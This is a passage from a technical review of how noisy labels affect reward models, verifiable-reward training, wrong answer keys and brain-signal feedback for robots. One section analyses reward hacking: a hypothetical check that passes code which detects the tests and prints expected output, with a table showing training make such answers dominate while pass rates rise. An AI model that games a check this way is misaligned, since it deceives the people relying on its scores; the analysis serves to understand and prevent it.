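Im and Li tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, flipping from 0% to 50% of the labels in steps of 5 percentage points. In each training example, the model chose between two responses to a statement about a behaviour. The model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart for one behaviour, a willingness to make acausal trades, but only 5.1 apart for another, a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the first behaviour held up to a higher error rate than accuracy on the second, which soon began to fall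 almost linearly towards 50%.

Robustness also depended on the model. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions separated the statements more widely than the base model and was the most robust of the three models tested. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated them least and was the least robust. A model with better representations therefore learns more from the same noisy labels, at least on simple tasks like these.

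### When networks memorise wrong labels

A network can rely on memorised labels only from its second pass through a dataset, because on the first pass each label is new to it. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in reward models' performance during a second pass over the same data. The developers therefore made a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality examples, which several reward models had relabelled. They then trained on about 350,000 high-quality examples with a lower learning rate, so that each label changed the network less. Even for the most reliable labels, they set the target probability to 99.9% instead of 100%, which keeps the fitted reward gaps finite.

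Repeated passes sometimes do less harm. Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for five passes on a dataset of graded preferences, after replacing some of the grades with random ones. The reward model scored 75.7% on the RewardBench benchmark when half of the grades were random, and 53.2%, about the same as guessing, when all of them were. A random grade favours the right answer about half the time, so randomizing half of the grades resembles an error rate of roughly 25%. Accuracy fell least on questions about safety and more on difficult conversations and reasoning.

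*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models preferentially memorise pairs with wide gaps, and that they also memorise shortcuts peculiar to one dataset. Test pairs from the same dataset contain the same shortcuts, so testing on them can make a reward model look more accurate than it is.

The usual protection is early stopping, which means ending training when performance on held-out labels stops improving. If 20% of the held-out labels are also flipped at random, the better of two reward models still scores higher on average, but detecting the difference takes about 2.8 times as many held-out labels as with clean labels. Early stopping does not help against errors that depend on content, because the held-out labels contain the same errors.

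Recent work suggests that some reasoning models memorise much more than others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained language models, usually on 2,048 questions with known answers, and replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science. Llama models got worse with 50% wrong labels, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Llama fitted the wrong labels nearly as fast as the right ones, which is a sign of memorisation according to the paper.

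Tolerating 70% wrong keys is consistent with the limit of one half for binary labels. A wrong key is one of many possible wrong answers, and the mistakes on different questions need not have anything in common. Correct answers follow from methods that work on many questions, so a model can still learn those methods from a minority of correct keys. A flipped binary label always supports the one opposite answer, so flipped labels outweigh correct ones once they are the majority.

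### Simulated labellers for robots

B-Pref, a benchmark published in 2021 by Lee, Smith and their co-authors, gives robotics researchers a standard set of imperfect labellers. In it, a simulated person compares short stretches of a robot's movement using a known reward. Gao and colleagues describe five ways the simulated person can behave. It may choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, judge mainly by the end of each movement, refuse to compare two bad movements, declare a tie when two are similar, or flip a fixed share of the labels. Only the last is the kind of label error that ε measures. The others change which preferences people express or which pairs receive a label.

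The effect of these labellers depends on the task. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a separate reward and policy for each of 12 simulated users, both with error-free labels and with B-Pref's noise. For ordinary reward models, noise lowered the users' average satisfaction in two settings, from 0.34 to 0.31 and from 0.18 to 0.16, and raised it in the other two, from 0.25 to 0.31 and from 0.215 to 0.220.

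Such results are uneven partly because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward can still do well. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, took 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, flipped up to 40% of them, and trained policies on a fixed collection of recorded movements. The next table shows results for SARA, the method Rajaram and colleagues propose, and for other methods on a task in which a simulated robot walks. The correlations compare the learned reward with the true one, and the returns measure how well the policy walked.

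| Flipped labels | Bradley–Terry model: correlation | Bradley–Terry model: return | SARA: correlation | SARA: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 109.7 | 0.84 | 108.4 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 109.9 | 0.86 | 108.7 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 109.4 | 0.81 | 108.4 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 93.7 | 0.51 | 109.0 |

With 20% of labels flipped, the Bradley–Terry reward was almost unrelated to the true reward, yet the policy walked as well as before. Many of the recorded movements came from an expert, so a policy that stayed close to them walked well regardless of the reward. Someone who looked only at returns would conclude that flipping up to 20% of labels is harmless.

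SARA's rewards held up better because the method averages more thoroughly. It ignores which movement was preferred to which, combines all the preferred movements into one representation, and rewards a new movement for resembling it. A mislabelled movement that looks unlike the rest therefore has little influence. On a hopping task with 20% of labels flipped, the policy's return was 83 with SARA. It fell to 64 when Rajaram and colleagues learned from individual movements instead of the whole set, with a Bradley–Terry reward on top. But with error-free labels on another hopping task, the Bradley–Terry model did better, reaching 90 to SARA's 80.

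### Why more noisy data seemed to make a reward worse

One experiment appears to contradict the argument that more labels compensate for errors. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained rewards for simulated robot arms on 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. When the labels contained errors, the policies seemed to get worse as the dataset grew from 7,140 comparisons to 52,326, even though the share of wrong labels was almost the same (2.7% and 2.9%).

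Too little averaging is an unlikely explanation. If those errors had been random flips, the equivalence ratio would have been only 1.13, but the number of comparisons rose more than sevenfold. The simulated person actually chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, so the wrong labels reflected indecision, which the reward model already allows for. Memorisation is also doubtful because the researchers used early stopping.

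The larger dataset contained less new evidence than its size suggests. Tien and colleagues made each dataset by comparing every possible pair from a fixed set of movements. The 7,140 comparisons came from 120 movements and the 52,326 from 324, so seven times as many labels covered only 2.7 times as many movements. Additional comparisons of the same movements provide little information about movements outside the set.

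This gap in the data led to a poor policy even without label errors. On a task in which an arm has to reach a target, a reward learned from the largest error-free dataset ordered 96.6% of test pairs correctly. But the policy trained on it made the arm spin at high speed and reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. Fast movement had been slightly correlated with success in the recordings. The learned policy's true reward also fell from −11.9 with the middle dataset to −42.7 with the largest, so label errors are not needed to explain why more data made the policy worse.

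Label errors may still have made the problem worse. Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one for a robot that feeds a patient. On movements like those in the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from error-free labels (a distance of 0.136 compared with 0.165). On the movements that the trained policies produced, which the training data did not cover, it was further away (0.164 compared with 0.130).

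The evidence that a larger dataset does harm is weak. The researchers adjusted the training settings only on the middle dataset, which may have put the largest one at a disadvantage. On the reaching task, the policy trained on the largest noisy dataset also stayed slightly closer to the recorded movements than its error-free counterpart, whereas it should have moved further from them if label errors had led it into unfamiliar situations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels were noisy, suggests that more samples are needed before errors average out.

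## What a policy loses when its reward is noisy

Errors in a reward matter only if they make the trained policy worse, and a reward's accuracy does not always predict how well the policy performs. Rajaram and colleagues' simulated robot walked well despite a poor reward. Tien and colleagues' robot arm failed even though its reward ordered nearly all test pairs correctly. The loss depends on how much the policy still has to learn from the labels and on whether training rewards it for the classifier's mistakes.

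### Why losing labels can cost little

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives how much a policy can gain from M comparisons. Its model treats the rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. On average, the best of n draws is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. For 100 draws the average is about 2.5 standard deviations, and for 10,000 it is only about 3.9. Even with perfect labels, the policy can therefore gain at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations.

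Drift also limits the gain. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting model is at most K, the gain is at most √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller of the two limits applies, so there is little point in letting K grow much beyond ln M.

To show that a policy can come close to these limits, the paper takes about √(2M) answers, compares every pair once, and ranks the answers by their share of wins. Each share averages many labels, so indecision mostly cancels out and the top-ranked answer is nearly the best. For large datasets, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit, so it grows like √(log M).

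The proof assumes that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so it doesn't cover classifiers that flip labels. But flipping labels at random with probability ε multiplies the expected difference between any two win rates by 1 − 2ε, so the same ranking should work with enough labels.

On such a flat curve, losing a constant fraction of the labels reduces the gain only slightly. At an error rate of 20%, 300,000 labels carry at most as much information as 108,000 clean ones, and at 40%, at most as much as 12,000. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), it falls by 4% in the first case and 14% in the second. Small datasets lose more. With 1,000 labels and a 40% error rate, the gain falls by 27%. Extra labels also add little on this curve, and doubling 300,000 clean labels would raise the gain by less than 3%.

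In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the labels and the true rewards. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned rewards using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, selected answers with the learned reward, and recorded the highest true reward achieved at any selection strength. For the smallest model with error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M, which is slightly steeper than the predicted √(log M), explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two.

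In a second version, the labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of the 300,000 differed from the error-free ones. The predicted curve still explained 95% to 96% of the variation. This supports the shape of the curve under noise, but the paper doesn't report how much the noise reduced the reward.

The test also leaves out several things that matter for a real classifier. The "wrong" labels came from indecision, so they fell mostly on close pairs, where a mistake does little harm. Only the two smaller models learned from noisy labels. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they used the true reward to find how strongly to select, which engineers normally cannot do.

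### When a pass-or-fail check is the reward

For mathematics and code, engineers often skip the reward model. A program or an AI judge passes or fails each answer, and the policy trains directly on these verdicts, usually with GRPO. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out what happens when some verdicts are wrong.

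Let w be the probability that the policy answers a given question wrongly. A right answer passes more often than a wrong one by J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation s, so after rescaling, right answers lead by J/s on average. Three steps then lead from this gap to the change in w:

1. Write w as σ(z), where z is a number that training adjusts.
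2. With a learning rate η, the average update lowers z by η · w(1 − w) · J/s.
3. A small change in z changes w by w(1 − w) times as much.

Together, these give

change in w per step = −η · (J/s) · [w(1 − w)]².

Everything on the right except J and the minus sign is positive, so the direction of change depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, wrong answers become more common until they dominate. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but doesn't change the final outcome.

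The slowdown gets worse as the policy improves. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%, J is 0.7. When half of the answers are wrong, the policy improves at 70% of the speed it would have with perfect verdicts. This falls to 56% when 10% are wrong and 23% when 1% are wrong. When few answers are wrong, perfect verdicts are nearly all the same, so their spread s is small and the rescaling amplifies the few differences that remain. False negatives keep s from shrinking toward zero. Late in training, the share of wrong answers w therefore falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, rather than 1/t² as it would without false negatives.

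Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, which seems milder than the equivalence ratio of 1/J² = 4. Their estimate is lower because it follows the average update and ignores its random variation. To keep that variation equally small relative to the progress made, engineers would also need twice as many answers per step, or four times as many answers in total.

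The result assumes that the steps are small and that each one uses fresh answers from the current policy. The policy must already answer correctly some of the time, because GRPO can only make the kinds of answers it already gives more likely. The chance that an answer passes must depend only on whether it is right or wrong.

The slogan also assumes that there is no drift penalty. With one, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the starting model. A smaller J leaves that point closer to the start, so noise changes where learning ends, however long training continues. When the penalty is strong, the improvement is nearly proportional to J/s.

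Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the verdict on each answer at random and made two passes through the data. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | J | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
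| 30% | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Performance changed sharply where J crosses zero, as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly large for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suspect that the policy began to write answers beyond the length limit, which automatically scored zero and so pushed J down further. The runs were too short to show whether noise affects the final result, but it did reduce the improvement within a fixed training budget. With a J of 0.7, the model achieved 73% of the improvement that perfect verdicts gave.

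In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false negatives seem to do less harm than false positives. The late-training result that Rad and colleagues cite in support predicts the opposite, that learning is faster without false negatives. The early part of training explains the finding better. On a problem that the policy gets wrong 87% of the time, a check that never passes a wrong answer produces a small s, and the formula then predicts learning more than twice as fast. The actual advantage was smaller, perhaps because about three quarters of the groups of eight answers would contain no passes, and the policy learns nothing from such groups.

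### Errors that change on every visit

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. For each problem, the policy wrote 16 answers, and with some probability the researchers inverted every test result for the whole group. They made a new random draw whenever the problem came up again. The next table averages scores from two evaluations late in training, over three to six runs per error rate. A score of 1 means every answer passes every test, and the untrained model scored 0.487.

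| Error rate | Score | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The intervals allow for losses of up to about 3 points at an error rate of 20%, and they do not include the uncertainty from using only 90 test problems. The researchers also never corrupted the fixed penalty for answers without a proper code block, so part of the improvement may reflect better formatting, which the policy could learn from that clean signal.

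Training length probably explains much of the difference from the result of Rad and colleagues, whose policy trained on each problem only twice. The policy of Plesner and colleagues trained on each problem about 33 times, with a new chance of a label error each time. With 33 labels per problem, inverted labels outnumber correct ones on under 1% of problems at an error rate of 30%, but on 12% at 40%. The score also falls sharply between those two rates. In effect, Plesner and colleagues collected more than 30 labels per problem, so their result agrees with the argument that extra queries compensate for random errors.

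Inverting a whole group is an unusually mild form of noise. It flips the sign of GRPO's rescaled rewards, so the average update is 1 − 2ε times the clean one. If all 16 answers are equally good, they remain tied after the inversion and the policy does not change.

Errors on single answers break such ties. If all 16 answers are right but the check wrongly fails one, that answer's reward is 3.9 standard deviations below the group's average, so training strongly discourages a correct answer. At an error rate of 10%, the check wrongly fails at least one answer in 81% of all-correct groups, and all-correct groups become more common as the policy improves. The errors favour no particular answer, but they make the updates more erratic.

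The experiments support this explanation, though each setting with single-answer errors had only one or two runs. At an error rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B ended at 0.883 when errors affected whole groups and at 0.863 when they affected single answers. For GLM4 9B, the scores were 0.895 and 0.835. Both models ended at 0.884 with clean training. A decoder or an AI judge that assesses answers one at a time makes the more harmful single-answer errors, while a flipped pairwise label is a milder whole-group error because it reverses a group of two.

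### Errors that stay the same

A wrong answer key causes the same error every time the policy visits the question. The correct answer always fails, and any answer that matches the key passes. The true positive rate for that question is therefore zero, and J is zero or negative, even if J is high on average over the dataset. More visits cannot help, so the policy can improve on the question only through skills it learns on other questions.

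Earlier work had trained a model on mathematics problems with supposedly only wrong answer keys and reported accuracy within 5% of clean training. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked those keys with GPT-5 Pro and by hand, and excluded 16.4% of them because they were right or might be. Some problems had several valid answers, and some keys gave the right answer in an unexpected form.

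They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes on problems whose answer keys were actually wrong. Accuracy was 8.5% to 10.0% lower than with clean data, and about the same as when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When some of the keys were correct, the drop was smaller, starting at 1.5% with 10% of the keys wrong.

Zhu and Kang tried five improved versions of GRPO with half of the answer keys wrong, and all five remained 3.1% to 7.3% behind clean training. One version corrects the rewards for known error rates, and they gave it the true rates. But it uses a single average rate, which is wrong for every question when half of the questions have a perfect key and half have a wrong one.

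Human mistakes had similar effects. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 questions sampled from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original version instead of the corrected one.

### Why the choice of wrong answer matters

A wrong key affects GRPO only if the policy sometimes produces the matching answer. Otherwise every answer fails, the rewards are tied, and the question contributes nothing to training. Using Qwen3-4B-Base and 800 mathematics problems, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared wrong keys that the model was unlikely to write with wrong keys that were mistakes it had just made. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained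 model scored 24.8.

| Wrong keys | Answers the policy is unlikely to give | Mistakes the policy makes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The policy still improved a lot when 90% of the answer keys were unreachable, learning from roughly 80 good questions. But it ended up worse than it started when the same share of keys was copied from its own mistakes.

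Many policies can improve with little data because they already have most of the necessary skill. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained about 30 points on a standard benchmark by training on eight questions. A run with 2,048 questions had gained no more at the same point in training. When a policy has far more labels than it needs, an error that only removes information does little harm.

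The same paper found that in most settings, models trained with up to 30% wrong keys performed nearly as well on tests as models trained with correct ones. At higher error rates, Qwen tolerated wrong keys better than Llama, which the paper attributes to how well each model's written reasoning supports its answers. On mathematics, Llama's reasoning often did not support its answer, even when the answer was right.

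To test this, the researchers further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with full reasoning. After that, the model could learn from data in which 70% of the answer keys were wrong. Neither a model trained only on the worked solutions nor Meta's instruction-tuned version could learn at that error rate.

Yang and colleagues repaired some of the damage by replacing keys during training. Their method adopts the policy's most common answer as the new key if that answer has become steadily more frequent and was also the most common in earlier passes. With half of the keys wrong, this raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9 when the wrong keys were unreachable, and from 35.5 to 41.9 when they were the model's own mistakes. With 90% of the keys taken from the model's own mistakes, the score reached only 25.1, because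 the policy's most common answer is unreliable when training has mostly rewarded errors.

Keeping the examples with the smallest loss, a common remedy for noisy labels, lowered the score from 35.5 to 18.1, because in GRPO a small loss often means that all the answers passed or all failed, not that the answer key is right.

### Setting the experiments side by side

The titles of these papers conflict more than their results do.

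| Experiment | Error | On the next visit | Compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | 10% of right and 20% of wrong answers misjudged | New error | 2.2 points lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | 30% of groups inverted | New error | 2.0 points lower |
| Same | 10% of single answers inverted | New error | 2 to 5 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% wrong keys | Same error | 1.5% lower |
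| Same | 62% human errors | Same error | 5.7% to 12.1% lower |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | 30% wrong keys | Same error | Close in most settings |

The losses are all modest at low error rates. The studies differ more at high rates, partly because they compare against different baselines. A Qwen model trained with 70% of its answer keys wrong still improves on its starting point, but it can perform well below the same model trained on clean data.

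The stated error rates are not fully comparable either. If 16% of the supposedly wrong keys in a dataset are right, a stated error rate of 70% is really 59%.

### How training finds the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's error rate depends on the answers it labels, and training changes those answers, so the rate may not stay fixed as the analysis so far has assumed.

Even random errors in a learned reward affect which answers rank highest. Suppose each answer's score is its true reward plus an independent error, and both have a standard deviation of one. The best-scoring of 100 answers has a score about 3.5 above the average, but its true reward is only about 1.8 above, because a top score usually reflects a positive error as well as a high true reward. Choosing by true reward would give an answer about 2.5 above the average. More labels help in this case by reducing the errors.

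They don't help if the classifier reliably passes some kind of bad answer. Imagine a check that passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of ordinary mistakes, but 98% of one rare mistake that it overlooks, such as code that detects the tests and prints the expected output. At first, only 1% of the policy's answers are of this kind. J is 0.78, which looks safe. The next table shows the best policy under drift penalties of different weights β, with the chance of passing as the reward:

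| β | Correct answers | Ordinary mistakes | Overlooked mistakes | Answers that pass | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 51% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 95.4% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 89% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | under 0.1% | 4.3% | 90% | 14% |
| 0.02 | 47.8% | 0 | 52.2% | 94% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 1.6% | 0 | 98.4% | 98% | 97% |

Moderate training nearly doubles the share of correct answers, but further training replaces them with answers that make the mistake the classifier misses. The pass rate rises throughout, so the reward doesn't show the decline. The classifier doesn't change, but its error rate rises from 11% to 97% because training makes the answers it misclassifies more common.

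This is consistent with Rad and colleagues' formula, which assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of passing. When the chances differ, J has to be positive for each kind of wrong answer, not just on average. Rad and colleagues note that the two error rates may drift during training, but their experiments kept both fixed.

The AI judges that Plesner and colleagues tested may show this effect. Instead of running the tests, a language model predicted whether each piece of code would pass them. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy ended at 0.869, not far below the 0.884 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct code, but the smaller one also passed more bad code. Each judge was used in only one run, and Plesner and colleagues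 did not identify which mistakes the policy had learned to make, so the cause is uncertain.

Rewards based on a model's own answers fail in a similar way. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, one experiment rewarded any answer that matched the policy's most common answer to the question. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, as it converged on a single output that always matched the majority answer. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were also easy to match, because they came from the model's own mistakes. The average reward during training was 149% higher than with clean keys, but the resulting policy was worse.

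Repeating the query does not protect against an overlooked mistake, because the check passes it nearly every time. A stronger drift penalty or an earlier stop limits the damage, but choosing either well requires some clean labels on the policy's current answers. Testing the classifier before training is not enough. In the example, a sample of 100 starting answers would contain only one overlooked mistake on average, and engineers could easily dismiss it as one of the classifier's 11 or so ordinary errors.

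## Classifiers that read brain signals and facial expressions

Making up for errors with more labels is hard when the labels are decoded from brain signals. The decoders are often only 70% to 80% accurate, or lower, and matching one clean label takes 6.25 noisy labels at 70% accuracy and 2.8 at 80%. The labels also arrive no faster than a person can watch a robot act. Researchers accept these drawbacks because the method needs no deliberate answer. People who cannot speak or press a button could give feedback this way, and others could give it just by watching.

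### From a reaction to a binary label

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp through a cap of electrodes. When people notice a mistake, whether their own or a robot's, the voltage follows a typical pattern called an *error-related potential*. In a review of 13 studies, Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, describe a dip about 80 milliseconds after a person's own mistake, followed by a larger peak between 200 and 500 milliseconds. The reaction is involuntary, but a single one is hard to distinguish from the brain's other activity. Software has to learn to recognise it:

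1. A person wearing the cap watches a robot make moves that the researchers know to be right or wrong.
2. The software cuts out about a second of the recording around each move and filters it.
3. A classifier learns to distinguish the recordings of wrong moves from those of right ones.
4. While the robot learns, the classifier estimates the probability that the person has just noticed a mistake. Above a threshold, it raises an alarm, which serves as the label "bad". No alarm means "good".

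Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead and measures changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the blood responds five to seven seconds late, and a robot may make several more moves in that time. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) therefore classify stretches of signal about that long by whether the robot was acting well at the end of each stretch.

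A camera can pick up facial reactions. The robot arm in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) treats certain facial movements and spoken reactions as signs that it has made an error, and users can also report errors aloud. But facial expressions are ambiguous. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) tries to detect misunderstandings between people and a talking robot from the people's faces, and asks when users intend to give negative feedback. If users visibly react to only half of a robot's mistakes, even a perfect classifier of facial expressions will miss the other half.

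The accuracy figures below compare the decoder's output with the correct action, not with the person's opinion of it. The errors therefore include cases where the person overlooked a mistake or disagreed about what the robot should do.

### A robot that learned gestures

*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) was an early success. A robot arm learned which of three movements to make for each of a person's three hand gestures. Its only reward during the session came from the person's EEG.

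With a simulated arm and seven people, the decoder detected 95% of wrong movements and raised false alarms on 14% of correct ones. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on wrong and on correct movements, was 91%. The arm's choice was correct in 89% of the 90 attempts per person, and most of its mistakes came in the first half. With a real arm, balanced accuracy was 90% and the arm's choice was correct 92% of the time. The researchers gave the robot a head start of three examples of each gesture with perfect feedback.

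The decoder checked two overlapping stretches of each recording, and the robot received a reward only if neither contained a sign of an error. This rule misses fewer mistakes but raises more false alarms. Suppose checking one stretch alone would catch 80% of mistakes and raise false alarms on 20% of correct actions. If errors on the two stretches were independent, the rule would catch 96% of mistakes and raise false alarms on 36% of correct actions. Youden's J would stay at 0.6, but the share of wrong actions that earn a reward would fall from 20% to 4%.

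Missed mistakes seemed to matter more than false alarms. When the decoder misses a mistake, the robot gets the same reward for a wrong movement as for a right one. After a false alarm, the robot only goes without one reward for a right movement, which it will probably try again. With the real arm, the robot made more mistakes when the decoder caught a smaller share of them. This evidence is weak, though, because the two lowest catch rates, 50% and 57%, were measured on only six and seven mistakes.

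### Why most alarms can be false

Once a robot rarely makes mistakes, most alarms can be false even if the decoder is quite accurate. Suppose 10 of every 100 actions are wrong, and the decoder flags 80% of the wrong actions and 20% of the right ones. It then raises 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so only 31% of its alarms are correct. The absence of an alarm is far more reliable, since only 2 of the 74 actions without one are wrong.

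As a result, a learner that abandons an action after the first alarm has a 49% chance of abandoning a good action within three tries and an 89% chance within ten.

A learner that averages over repeated viewings of an action can use the same alarms, because a wrong action causes an alarm 80% of the time and a right action only 20% of the time. If the learner gets five viewings of each action and labels an action wrong when more than half of them cause an alarm, 64% of the actions it labels wrong are actually wrong. With eleven viewings, this rises to 90%. Both figures assume that the decoder errs independently each time.

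The reward scheme in a later study shows how averaging works without votes. In *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020), the robot gains 1 point when there is no alarm and loses 0.25 when there is one. With the decoder in the example, a right action averages 0.75 points and a wrong one averages 0. The robot can find the right action by comparing these averages, even though most of its penalties follow right actions.

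In the 2017 experiment, the published rates similarly imply that only about 45% of the alarms for the simulated arm marked real mistakes. For one person, about 23 of 29 alarms were false, yet the arm chose wrongly only 6 times in 90.

Alarms also become less reliable as the robot makes fewer mistakes. When only 2% of actions are wrong, about one in 13 of the example decoder's alarms is correct. Most of the experiments that Achanccaray and colleagues review have much higher error rates, because the researchers staged mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials. At those rates, 50% to 68% of the decoder's alarms would be correct.

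### Penalising every alarm or fitting a model first

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of using alarms to teach a program to navigate a maze. In the simpler one, a person watches every step of training, and each alarm subtracts a penalty from the program's reward. This method took about 2,070 labels per person.

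In the other, the person watches 20 complete attempts before training begins. The researchers fit a model of which moves the person considers right, allowing for errors in the labels. The model then supplies an extra reward that shrinks during training. This took about 506 labels, 76% fewer than penalizing each alarm, and the program still learned faster. Overall, training was 2.25 times as fast with the feedback as without it.

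The result favours fitting a model to all the labels over reacting to each alarm. The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because a search procedure had generated the 20 attempts and steered them towards the goal. Those attempts may have been more informative than the program's own early exploration.

Two studies from 2025 examined how strongly a robot should respond to the decoder. Both used the decoder's probability directly, so an uncertain reading counted for less than a confident one. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to carry an object past obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with EEG feedback, compared with none when its only rewards and penalties were for success and collisions. A detailed hand-designed reward gave 54%.

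On a similar task, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, found that giving the EEG reward a moderate weight worked best. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without EEG, 37% with a weight of 0.3, and 14% with a weight of 0.5. At the highest weight, it became overcautious. But in the other study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results, so neither 0.3 nor 0.7 is the best weight in general.

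These two studies are weaker evidence about real feedback than their results suggest, because nobody reacted to what the simulated arm did. The EEG came from twelve people who had watched a different robot, and neither paper describes how the researchers matched each recorded reaction to an action of the arm.

### Accuracy differs from person to person

Some people's brain signals are much easier to decode than others'. The last two columns of the next table show the equivalence ratio that the measured rates would give if errors were random, first when half of the actions are wrong and then when only 10% are. The ratios for the fNIRS decoders and for Wang and colleagues' decoders are based on the assumption that both kinds of error are equally common.

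| Decoder | Wrong actions caught | False alarms on right actions | Ratio, half wrong | Ratio, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), simulated arm, average | 95% | 14% | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, easiest person to decode | 80% | 15% | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, average of twelve people | 73% | 30% | 5.4 | 14 |
| Xu and colleagues, hardest person to decode | 60% | 44% | 39 | 108 |
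| Wang and colleagues, most accurate | 73% | 27% | 4.7 | 11 |
| Wang and colleagues, least accurate usable | 55% | 45% | 100 | 276 |
| fNIRS, two classes (2026) | 67–72% | 28–33% | 5.2–8.7 | 13–22 |

The assumption that the error rate is below one half can therefore hold for one person and fail for another. Wang and colleagues tested six people on a task in which a simulated arm reaches around an obstacle. For two of them, the decoder was right only about 51% of the time, which made their feedback useless. At that accuracy, even 1,000 labels, the researchers' upper limit, would be worth less than one clean label.

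For the other four, the feedback helped the robot learn. In simulations of the same task, Wang and colleagues used either 1,000 labels with 60% accuracy or 300 with 70%, and the robot learned to reach the target in most runs. By the formula, these amounts are worth 40 and 48 clean labels. The researchers chose the amounts, so the closeness of 40 and 48 doesn't confirm the formula, but the simulations show how little information was enough.

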